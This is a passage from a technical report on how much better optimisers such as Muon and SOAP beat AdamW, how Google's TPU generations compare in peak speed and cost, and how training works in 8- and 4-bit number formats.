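Many of the larger speedups claimed for new optimisers were measured against a badly tuned AdamW. The training recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model with about 100 million parameters, and several papers on new optimisers used this recipe for their AdamW baseline. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. In one of their searches, the best learning rate was 0.008, more than 13 times the recipe's. A new optimiser that is twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 recipe may therefore be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

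A comparison can still be unfair when both optimisers use the same settings. Weight decay worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW but at about 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the signs of its updates, so a shared value puts one of them at a disadvantage. Even a well-tuned baseline can mislead if the training setup has a flaw. The developers of Sophia, which estimates the curvature for each parameter, tuned AdamW's learning rate correctly for their software, but AdamW needed a much lower rate there because the software did not fully shuffle the training text. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

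SOAP's developers reported that it clearly outperformed AdamW. They used settings common in public training software, in which the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training and weight decay is very weak. Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW outperformed SOAP when they let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed an extra term from the loss. They trained a model with 583 million parameters on 13 billion tokens.

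Researchers can also go wrong by comparing optimisers before training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which reduces the loss further, by different amounts for different optimisers. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this phase. Some settings produced a fast early drop and then a plateau. The ranking can also change with the length of the run. On a model with 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues found SOAP ahead of AdamW up to the Chinchilla amount of data, but AdamW had overtaken it by the end of a run about three times as long.

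The hardware can influence the result through the batch size. Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, with 124 to 720 million parameters, to compare 11 optimisers. At the largest size, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradient. Muon was not among the best, although Wen and colleagues had found that it clearly beat MARS.

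Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to batch size. Their 128 TPU chips only reached full speed with batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Semenov and colleagues apparently used one to eight GPUs, which run small batches well, and tuned most thoroughly at about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens per batch. Small batches favour optimisers that average out noise, while matrix-based optimisers do better with large ones. But at 720 million parameters, Semenov's batches held a million tokens and Muon still lost. Wen and colleagues attribute that result to tuning. Their best learning rates for a model of similar size were about four times as high as Semenov's, and they tuned Muon's learning rate separately for the embeddings.

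According to Wen and colleagues, matrix-based optimisers and look-ahead momentum also sped up training relative to AdamW in AlgoPerf, a competition that tests optimisers on a range of training tasks. This provides some outside support for the matrix-based methods.

### Whether the gain shrinks as models grow

A 1.1-fold speedup at a billion parameters would hardly matter for a training budget of 10^25 FLOP, and it would not matter at all if it continued to shrink as models grew. If Wen's speedup kept falling at the rate it fell between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, it would disappear at about 3 billion.

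Other groups found no such decline. Liu and colleagues, from the team behind the Chinese Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW across models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues object that this study used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimisers and compared them partway through training. The study also tested only the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

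*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the decline. Researchers can search for the best settings on a small model, but for a large one they have to scale those settings by a rule, and the right rule depends on the optimiser. Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs, so in a wider layer more parameters contribute to every output. Adam changes each parameter by about the same amount whatever the width, so the change in the output grows with the width, and the learning rate has to fall in proportion. Muon fixes the singular values of the whole update, which limits the change in the output. For a square matrix, its learning rate can stay the same as the model gets wider. A researcher who doubles the width and halves both optimisers' learning rates therefore keeps Adam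 at its best setting but runs Muon at half its best learning rate.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a rule for each optimiser that sets how the learning rate changes with the model's width. They also made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW across this range of sizes. When the learning rate did not follow the rule, the gains quickly disappeared as the models grew.

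Small tuning errors can have large effects because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues note that the scaling exponent for language models may be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, as large as the whole gain they report.

This may not explain Wen's result. Wen and colleagues did adjust their settings to model size, using formulas fitted separately for each optimiser, and part of the decline, from 1.4 to 1.3, occurred among models they had tuned directly. But the fall from 1.3 to 1.1 came at the one size where they extrapolated the settings. They checked the extrapolation for AdamW with a full search, and the loss was within 0.003 of the best they could find, a difference equivalent to about 2% of compute. If the formulas worked less well for Muon, its advantage would have seemed to shrink. The two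 studies also used different amounts of data. Qiu's comparison is for compute-optimal training, while Wen's figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on up to eight times the Chinchilla amount.

### Constant or exponent

The disagreement is about whether a better optimiser changes only the constant in a scaling law or also the exponent. Suppose an optimiser has a 1.4-fold gain in compute efficiency over AdamW at 10^20 FLOP. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is still 1.4 at 10^25 FLOP. If the new optimiser's exponent is 5% larger, the gain grows to 2.4. If it is 5% smaller, the new optimiser needs about a third more compute than AdamW. Small experiments would have to measure exponents to within a few per cent to tell these cases apart.

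Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, show that the data are far from that precise. They trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and Scion, a relative of Muon. They then fitted a separate Chinchilla-style law to each optimiser and repeated each fit with one run left out at a time. The estimated exponent for data was 0.38 for AdamW, 0.27 for Muon and 0.26 for SOAP, with standard deviations of 10 to 30% of these values. The fits also gave different irreducible losses, 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, although this loss should depend only on the text. An exponent that is too high can compensate for errors elsewhere in the formula, so quite different laws fit the same runs almost equally well. The same problem affects Wen's prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion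 parameters, which also relies on separate fits.

Volkova and colleagues therefore give all the optimisers the exponents they found for AdamW. In their law, each optimiser has only two numbers of its own:

L = A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β + E

A model with N parameters trained on D tokens using the tested optimiser performs as well as an AdamW model with ρ_N × N parameters and ρ_D × D tokens, so the compute-equivalent gain is ρ_N × ρ_D. If ρ_D = 2, for example, each token is as useful as two tokens with AdamW.

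For all the optimisers ρ_N was close to 1, so almost all of the gain came from the data term, ρ_D. On models in the style of OLMo, an open American model family, Muon had ρ_N = 0.96 and ρ_D = 2.08, a gain of 2.0. On Llama-style models, trained on a different dataset, it had ρ_N = 1.02 and ρ_D = 1.41, a gain of 1.4. SOAP's gains were 2.4 on the OLMo-style models and 1.7 on the Llama-style models. The Llama result for Muon agrees with that of Qiu and colleagues, who used the same architecture and dataset, while the OLMo result is close to the twofold gain that Liu and colleagues reported. Some of the disagreement over Muon may therefore come from differences in architecture and data rather than from bad tuning.

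The study assumes shared exponents, however, so it cannot show that they are really equal. The assumption is supported by the shared law's better predictions. When Volkova and colleagues fitted shared and separate laws to models below a billion parameters, the shared law predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate laws. But for Muon, the shared law's error on the fitted runs is several times that of a separate law, which may mean that the true exponents differ somewhat. The mathematical part of the paper also suggests that exponents can differ between optimisers. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the loss falls with a larger exponent under accelerated gradient descent, which uses momentum, than under plain gradient descent.

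Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that the exponent does change with the optimiser. Their toy model had one hidden layer of 25 to 5,000 fixed random units, so only the output weights were trained. They made the variance of the input fall off from one direction to the next, roughly as word frequencies do in natural language, and measured how fast the loss fell as they added units. The exponent was 0.12 for plain gradient descent and 0.31 for both natural gradient descent, which corrects fully for curvature, and a simplified Muon.

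Comparing Muon with gradient descent overstates the gain for language models, because their developers already use AdamW. Ramani and Jain's stand-in for AdamW had an exponent of 0.16. On these figures, doubling the size of the network cuts the loss by 11% with AdamW and 19% with Muon, which is still a large difference.

There is reason to doubt that the difference in exponents carries over to real models. With the hidden units fixed, the task is a linear regression, and plain gradient descent would reach the same minimum as the better methods if it ran for long enough. It ran for 2,000 steps, while natural gradient descent solved the problem exactly. At least part of the difference must therefore come from stopping gradient descent too early, and the shortfall would be greater in larger networks if these need more steps. Language models also stop training long before they reach a minimum,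 so the effect may be real for them too, but its size in the toy model is a poor guide to its size in a Transformer. Ramani and Jain treat the transfer to large language models as an open question and cite the shrinking gains reported by Wen as evidence against it.

Another result supports a constant gain. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) modified Muon to treat the length (norm) and direction of each weight matrix separately. With ordinary optimisers, weights tend to grow during training, and a step of a given size turns a longer matrix less. Hägele and colleagues hold the length fixed, learn separate scale factors for the rows and columns, and no longer need weight decay. The same learning rate then works for models of different widths, which removes much of the tuning problem that Qiu and colleagues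 describe.

Hägele and colleagues tested their modified Muon on mixture-of-experts models with up to 6.7 billion parameters (810 million active) and up to 44 billion training tokens. It reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute over the whole range, up to roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. This twofold gain combines Muon's advantage with that of the modification. The estimate may be somewhat high, because they tuned AdamW only on the smallest model and then scaled its settings with a published rule that they had not verified for their models.

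| Experiment | Optimiser | Parameters | Gain over AdamW | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Muon, SOAP | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 1.4 to 1.1 | shrinks |
| Qiu and colleagues | Muon, SOAP, Shampoo | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 | steady |
| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 50 million to 1.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.0 | steady by assumption |
| Hägele and colleagues | modified Muon | 270 to 810 million active | about 2 | steady |

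None of these experiments found a gain that grows with the size of a language model. A constant 1.4- to 2-fold gain fits most of them, but even the largest runs used less than 1/3,000 of 10^25 FLOP.

### Tokens, operations and time

Most of these comparisons count tokens, but a better optimiser may take longer over each update. Wen and colleagues justify counting tokens by arguing that good software can keep the extra work of matrix-based optimisers below 10%. Volkova and colleagues also timed their OLMo-style runs on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. When they fitted the same law with running time in place of tokens, SOAP's factor fell from 2.57 to 1.44. Muon's fell from 2.08 to 1.01, although the new fit also gave it the equivalent of a 22% larger model, so some advantage remained. Volkova and colleagues stress that these figures depend heavily on the software and hardware. Semenov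 and colleagues, who timed their optimisers on a single GPU, also found that SOAP slowed training the most as models grew.

Most of the time lost by using Muon does not count against a budget measured in operations. Muon's orthogonalisation adds only about 2% to the operations when the batch holds a million tokens, so a twofold gain in token efficiency is still almost a twofold gain in FLOP efficiency. The rest of the delay comes from things like moving data between chips and memory. A developer who rents chips by the hour therefore gains less from Muon than one who has to stay below a compute threshold, at least until the software improves.

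### Evidence from larger models

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP on an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion, of which 8 billion were active. They used datasets of one and three trillion tokens. Training 8 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 200 times the compute of Hägele's largest run.

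Khona and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP beat AdamW at every scale they tested, and that an improved version of SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Muon's gain disappears at 3 or 7 billion parameters. But the differences were largest with very large batches, where AdamW did worse, so the result conflicts less directly than it may seem with the small gain Wen found at ordinary batch sizes. Khona and colleagues chose learning rates by matching the typical update size across optimisers. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for Muon when model width changes, so the comparison may understate Muon's advantage.

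The matrix-based optimisers needed considerable engineering to work at this scale. SOAP's loss jumped repeatedly with large batches because its rotation lagged behind the current gradients. Khona and colleagues had to update the rotation at every step and change how SOAP estimates it. Standard training software splits each matrix across many chips, which suits AdamW, but Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix. The NVIDIA team therefore wrote a version of the software that assigns complete layers to individual chips.

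Some developers have already switched from AdamW to Muon. Wen and colleagues found that large models were still trained with AdamW, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Its developers used a variant of Muon with a safeguard against runaway growth in the attention layers. DeepSeek-V4 is another large model trained with Muon. These releases show that Muon is stable enough for very large training budgets, but they do not show its compute-equivalent gain at that scale. To measure that gain, a developer would have to train a second model of the same size with well-tuned AdamW.

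## Engineering measurements of tensor processing units

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, which repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Much of the work of a general-purpose processor (CPU) is fetching and decoding instructions, bringing numbers to its arithmetic units and storing the results. Other circuits predict which instruction will come next or rearrange the order of the work. These circuits help with programs whose course is hard to predict, but a matrix multiplication follows the same sequence every time. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory also takes much more energy than multiplying it.

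Google's tensor processing units omit most of this machinery. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) helped build the first one and describe it in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Its control circuits take up only 2% of the chip's area, compared with 30% for arithmetic and 37% for data buffers.

### How a systolic array works

A TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic cells with wires only to their neighbours. Each cell holds one weight (a parameter of the model). Inputs enter the grid from the left. In each clock cycle, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the input to the right and the new sum down.

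Suppose the input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The top two cells hold the weights 5 and 6, and the bottom two hold 7 and 8. The first input column, 1 then 3, enters the top row of cells. The second column, 2 then 4, enters the bottom row one cycle later.

| Cycle | Cell with 5 | Cell with 6 | Cell with 7 | Cell with 8 |
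|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The bottom cells output the four entries of the product. Because of the one-cycle delay, the input 2 reaches the cell holding 7 just as the partial sum 5 arrives from above.

The array reads each input and each weight from memory once, eight reads in all, and the partial sums never go back to memory. A processor that fetched both factors from memory for each of the eight multiplications would need 16 reads. The reduction grows with the size of the array. An array with 256 rows and columns uses each input in 256 multiplications after reading it once.

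In the example, the cells are idle half the time because the data take time to spread across the array and leave it. With 1,000 rows of inputs, the same array would finish in 1,002 cycles and its cells would hardly ever be idle. A systolic array therefore works best when many inputs pass through the same weights, as they do in training with large batches.

### The first TPU

Google started the tensor processing unit (TPU) project in 2013, after projecting that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It aimed for ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money. Jouppi and colleagues designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and it went into service in 2015.

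The first TPU has 65,536 multipliers in a 256 × 256 array. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so at 700 million cycles a second the chip has a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second. These are 8-bit integer operations, not floating-point operations. Multiplying 8-bit integers takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. When both inputs have 16 bits, the chip runs at a quarter of its 8-bit speed.

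This chip could only run models that Google had already trained, which is known as inference. For training, Google bought ordinary GPUs.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an NVIDIA K80 GPU from the same data centres. They used six programs that represented 95% of Google's inference work: two fully connected networks, two LSTMs and two convolutional networks.

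| Measure | TPU relative to CPU | TPU relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, all six programs counted equally | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Speed per chip, weighted by actual use | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 17 to 34 | 14 to 16 |
| Performance per watt, without the host CPU's power | 41 to 83 | 25 to 29 |

The TPU's speed relative to the GPU varied around these averages, from no faster on one of the LSTMs to 60 times as fast on one of the fully connected networks.

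Part of the advantage came from a limit on response time that does not apply to training. Users of an online service expect a quick answer, so the developers of one program allowed at most 7 milliseconds for almost every request. The GPU could meet this limit only with small batches, at 37% of its maximum speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. The TPU was 17 times as fast on this program under the limit, but less than 8 times as fast when both chips ran at maximum speed. The published averages would therefore be too optimistic as a guide to what the same design could do for training.

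### Chips that can train

The first TPU could not meet three requirements of training. Gradients can be extremely small, so 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, are too coarse. A training chip must also store intermediate results until it calculates the gradient, and then update the weights after every batch. Finally, a large model needs many chips, which must constantly exchange gradients.

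The second generation, in 2017, addressed all three. It introduced bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers, from about 10^−38 to 10^38, but has only two or three significant digits. Google also added fast memory next to the processor and direct links between chips. Google's developer site gives a peak of about 45 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

The links join chips into a pod, a cluster that can work on one model. In recent training pods, the chips form a three-dimensional grid whose rows close into rings, so each chip has six neighbours. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the links of one seventh-generation Ironwood chip carry 1,200 gigabytes a second. That is about 100 times the chip's share of the ordinary data-centre network, so a developer gains much from fitting a run into a single pod.

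The table gives peak rates in trillions of FLOP/s from the fourth generation onwards. The figures for v5p, Trillium and Ironwood come from Google Cloud's documentation. Those for TPU 8t come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Wccftech (2025) reported the v4 figures from Google's slides, and StorageReview lists those for v5e, a smaller and cheaper chip.

| Generation | Year | bfloat16 | FP8 (8-bit) | FP4 (4-bit) | Memory (GB) | Chips per pod |
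|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 2022 | 275 | – | – | 32 | 4,096 |
| v5e | 2023 | 197 | – | – | 16 | 256 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459, no gain | – | 95 | 8,960 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 918 | 918, no gain | – | 32 | 256 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614, half of it from the narrower format | – | 192 | 9,216 |
| 8t | 2026 | – | – | 12,600, about half of it from the narrower format | 216 | 9,600 |

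TPU 8t is the newest chip for large-scale training. Google announced it in April 2026, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed it as "coming soon" in mid-November.

Some of the largest increases in quoted peak speed come from narrower number formats. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* points out that Ironwood is five times as fast as v5p when both use bfloat16, but ten times as fast when Ironwood uses FP8 and v5p uses bfloat16. TPU 8t's peak is 2.7 times Ironwood's, but that compares FP4 on TPU 8t with FP8 on Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix unit. If so, TPU 8t's FP8 peak would be about 6,300 trillion FLOP/s, only 1.4 times Ironwood's.

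The same problem affects comparisons between whole systems. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports "nearly 3x" the performance per pod, from Ironwood's 42.5 exaFLOP/s (42.5 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second) to 121 exaFLOP/s. In the same number format, the increase would be closer to 1.4-fold. Google also claimed that an Ironwood pod had 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, but Data Center Dynamics noted that the claim compared 8-bit operations with 64-bit ones. A narrower format helps only if the model still trains well in it, and the Apertus team went back to 16 bits after trying 8.

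### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip reaches its peak rate only when every multiplier does useful work in every cycle. The first TPU, with a peak of 92 trillion operations a second, reached 86 trillion on one convolutional network but only 2.8 trillion, or 3% of peak, on one of the LSTMs. Its average over the six programs was 23% of peak.

The chip's speed was limited mainly by its memory, which delivered 34 billion bytes a second. In one of the fully connected networks, the chip used each one-byte weight for a batch of 200 inputs, which took 400 operations (a multiplication and an addition per input). This limited the chip to 34 billion × 400 = 13.6 trillion operations a second, 15% of its peak. The measured rate was 12.3 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that memory four times as fast would triple the chip's average performance, while a higher clock rate would have little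 effect.

A larger array would have made the chip slightly slower on average. One LSTM uses 600 × 600 matrices, which do not divide evenly into 256 × 256 blocks. The chip needs nine blocks, which take 18 microseconds in total. With 512 × 512 blocks it would need only four, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, because much of the array would be processing empty space. According to Google's developer site, Trillium returned to 256 × 256 arrays after generations with 128 × 128 arrays.

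In training, large batches reuse each weight many times, so memory bandwidth limits matrix multiplications less. Other steps use each number only once or twice. To add two bfloat16 numbers from memory and store the result, a chip moves six bytes for a single operation. Ironwood's memory can transfer 7.4 trillion bytes per second, enough for 1.2 trillion such additions per second, or 0.05% of the chip's peak rate. Software merges many of these steps to avoid trips to memory, but it cannot avoid every trip.

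As matrix arithmetic gets faster, these slower steps take up a larger share of the time. Suppose a run spends 60% of its time on matrix multiplication and a new chip does that part 2.7 times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole run is only 1.6 times as fast. TPU 8t could face this problem because its memory bandwidth is 12% lower than Ironwood's. Gupta and Mugazambi say its designers tried to counter it by letting the chip do more of the other steps while the matrix unit is busy.

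Google also advertises "goodput", the share of time in which a cluster makes progress instead of waiting or recovering from failures. Vahdat gives a target of over 97% for TPU 8t. Goodput is different from utilisation. A cluster that runs at 40% of peak while working, and works 97% of the time, has overall utilisation of 39%.

Forty per cent utilisation is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, given the 38–43% for Llama 3.1, although that model was trained on GPUs. At that rate in bfloat16, a full v4 pod would take about 257 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and an Ironwood pod would take two weeks. Ironwood's chips are 8.4 times as fast, and the rest of the 19-fold difference comes from its larger pod.

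### Training speed in MLPerf

Tests on complete systems avoid some of the problems with peak figures. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. If a narrow number format slows learning, the run needs more steps, which adds to the measured time.

In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA (2026) compared its Vera Rubin GPUs with the previous generation, GB300. Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU on the seven tests. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 GPUs took 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03. The faster run used about 71 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek's full training run used 2.788 million on older chips. MLPerf therefore tests a very small part of a real training project, and its runs are too short for hardware failures to matter much.

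The record times also depend heavily on the number of chips. In the June 2026 round, MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) gives three results for DeepSeek-V3 on NVIDIA hardware:

| GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |

With four times as many GPUs, training was 2.7 times as fast but used 46% more GPU time. Some of the extra time was spent on communication. Some may also have been spent on extra arithmetic, if the larger clusters used batches beyond the critical batch size.

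Progress from one round to the next can be misleading for the same reason. The best time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 minutes in NVIDIA's November 2025 results to 7.07 minutes in its June 2026 results. But the number of GPUs rose from 5,120 to 8,192, so the faster run used 13% more GPU time.

Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, using both Ironwood and NVIDIA GPUs, which Google also rents out. NVIDIA systems had the fastest time on all seven tests. The fastest time depends on how many chips a company enters and ignores their price, so these results don't show which chip is the better buy. Tom's Hardware notes that a single NVIDIA GPU is faster than a single TPU 8t, but that the fast links in a TPU pod connect 9,600 chips, compared with at most 576 for NVIDIA.

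### Performance per watt and per dollar

Most of the figures on energy efficiency come from Google. It reports that Trillium is 67% more energy-efficient than v5e. Google Cloud reports a twofold gain from Trillium to Ironwood, and Vahdat reports up to a twofold gain from Ironwood to TPU 8t. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of up to 6.7-fold in three years. *Google Unveils Ironwood, Its Seventh-Generation Tensor Processing Unit for LLMs, Gen AI* reports a nearly thirtyfold gain from the first Cloud TPU in 2018 to Ironwood in 2025, or about 63% a year. If that figure compares Ironwood's FP8 rate with the older chip's bfloat16 rate, the gain in the same number format is about fifteenfold, or 47% a year.

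Narrow formats also contribute to the latest gain, TPU 8t's doubled efficiency. ServeTheHome, reporting on a 2026 chip conference, attributes the doubling to how the chip handles training that mixes several formats, which is necessary because not all of the work can use FP4.

The energy use of whole training runs allows a rough comparison with GPUs. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) puts an Ironwood pod at about 10 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, a pod could perform 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, using 3.3 gigawatt-hours. The Apertus developers used 3.4 to 5 gigawatt-hours to perform 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP on NVIDIA chips, depending on which overheads are counted. Ironwood would then do 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation per unit of energy, but the Apertus chips were older, and the 40% utilisation is an assumption.

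Gupta and Mugazambi give TPU 8t up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training, though this is a seller's best case. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in September 2026 that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs. In one of its tests, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, according to its *AI inference glossary*. These results are for inference, but large customers seem to find TPUs worth buying for training too. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training.

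Suppose a developer has a $10 million budget and can choose between v5p and Ironwood. Actual prices depend on the contract, so the hourly rates here are illustrative round numbers.

| | v5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per chip-hour | $4 | $12 |
| Chip-hours for $10 million | 2.5 million | 833,000 |
| Peak in bfloat16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 459 | 2,307 |
| Sustained rate at 40% utilisation | 184 | 923 |
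| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.65 × 10^24 | 2.77 × 10^24 |

The headline number rises tenfold, but training compute rises only 1.7-fold. Half of the headline rise came from the narrower format, which the developer does not use here, and the higher price cancels most of what remains. If the developer reaches only 30% utilisation on the newer chip, the gain falls to 1.3-fold. At $8 an hour and 40% utilisation, it would be 2.5-fold. If Google's best case for TPU 8t held for this developer, the same money would pay for up to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, though partly in narrower formats.

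### A jump or a trend

The first TPU ran inference more than ten times as fast as the K80, a GPU that Google was using at the same time. Both chips used the same 28-nanometre manufacturing process, so the difference came from the design. The TPU's simple design still left plenty of room for improvement. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory alone would have made the TPU about three times as fast.

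Training performance probably jumped as well, but not only on TPUs. The second TPU's peak of 45 trillion FLOP/s was 16 times that of one K80 processor as Google ran it, or five times that of a full K80 card at its highest speed. Some of that gain came from using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA added matrix units to its GPUs in the same year, 2017. Its A100, from 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, slightly more than the 275 trillion of TPU v4.

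Since then, TPUs have followed a steep but fairly ordinary trend. Peak bfloat16 throughput per chip rose 51-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 64% a year. It grew about 44% a year up to v4, then roughly doubled every year from v4 to Ironwood. Part of the recent growth comes from larger chips, since Ironwood consists of two processors in one package. The basic design has changed little over five generations, as Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.

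Better chips explain only part of the growth in training budgets. If the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and chips get 64% faster each year, the remaining factor of 2.5 must come from other sources, such as more chips, longer runs and narrower number formats.

These all measure operations per second, per dollar or per joule, not how capable the resulting models are. Even MLPerf sets the same target quality for every system and compares only the time taken to reach it. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the 1.7-fold gain in the example would remove about 5% of the reducible loss, but only if the developer used the whole gain for a larger run.

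## Experiments in which chip and algorithm change together

Hardware affects both how many operations a training budget buys and how much a model learns from each one. Newer chips get much of their speed from short number formats, which add errors to training. Algorithms that can process many tokens at once also make better use of the chips, and some architectures are practical only if the links between chips are fast.

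### Training with fewer bits

Developers usually trained networks with 32-bit numbers (FP32) until *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) described how to do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits (FP16) without losing accuracy. One difficulty is that small updates can be lost to rounding. The next FP16 number above 1 is about 1.001, so a weight of 1 stays at 1 even after a thousand updates of 0.0001. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of every weight, apply the updates to that copy, and make a new 16-bit copy for each pass through the network. In one test, updating the 16-bit weights directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy. The chip also adds up products in 32 bits, because rounding every partial sum to 16 bits would lose the small terms.

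Small gradients can disappear too, since FP16 rounds magnitudes below about 3 × 10^−8 to zero. Loss scaling addresses this by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a factor such as 1,024. The software divides the gradients by the same factor before it updates the weights. If the factor is too large, the largest gradients overflow to infinity, so the software lowers the factor after an overflow and raises it again after successful steps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that bfloat16 needs no loss scaling because it covers the same range as FP32.

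With 8 or 4 bits, a single scaling factor is no longer enough. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, divides each matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and gives every block its own 8-bit scaling factor, chosen so that the block's largest number becomes 6. A further 32-bit factor applies to the whole matrix. Using small blocks limits the rounding error that one unusually large number causes in the others. For example, if a block's largest number is 12 and it also contains 5.2 and 0.4, its factor is 2. Dividing by 2 gives 6, 2.6 and 0.2, which round to 6, 3 and 0, so the chip treats the original numbers as 12, 6 and 0. If the largest number had been 0.6, the factor would have been 0.1 and 0.4 would have been represented exactly.

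*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds further protections. A Hadamard transform replaces the numbers in a block with scaled sums and differences, which spreads a large value over its neighbours. It is applied to both factors of a matrix product, so its effects cancel in the result. The chip rounds gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 2.6 becomes 3 60% of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out over many updates. The master weights and the optimiser's running averages stay in 32 bits, and about 15% of the large layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in 16 bits.

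Training in 8-bit formats raises the loss only slightly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that FP8 raised the loss by less than 0.25% relative to bfloat16 on test models with 16 and 230 billion parameters. The increase is larger with 4-bit formats. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP4 and once in FP8. The FP4 loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding, the FP4 model was almost three points behind, though NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests contributed.

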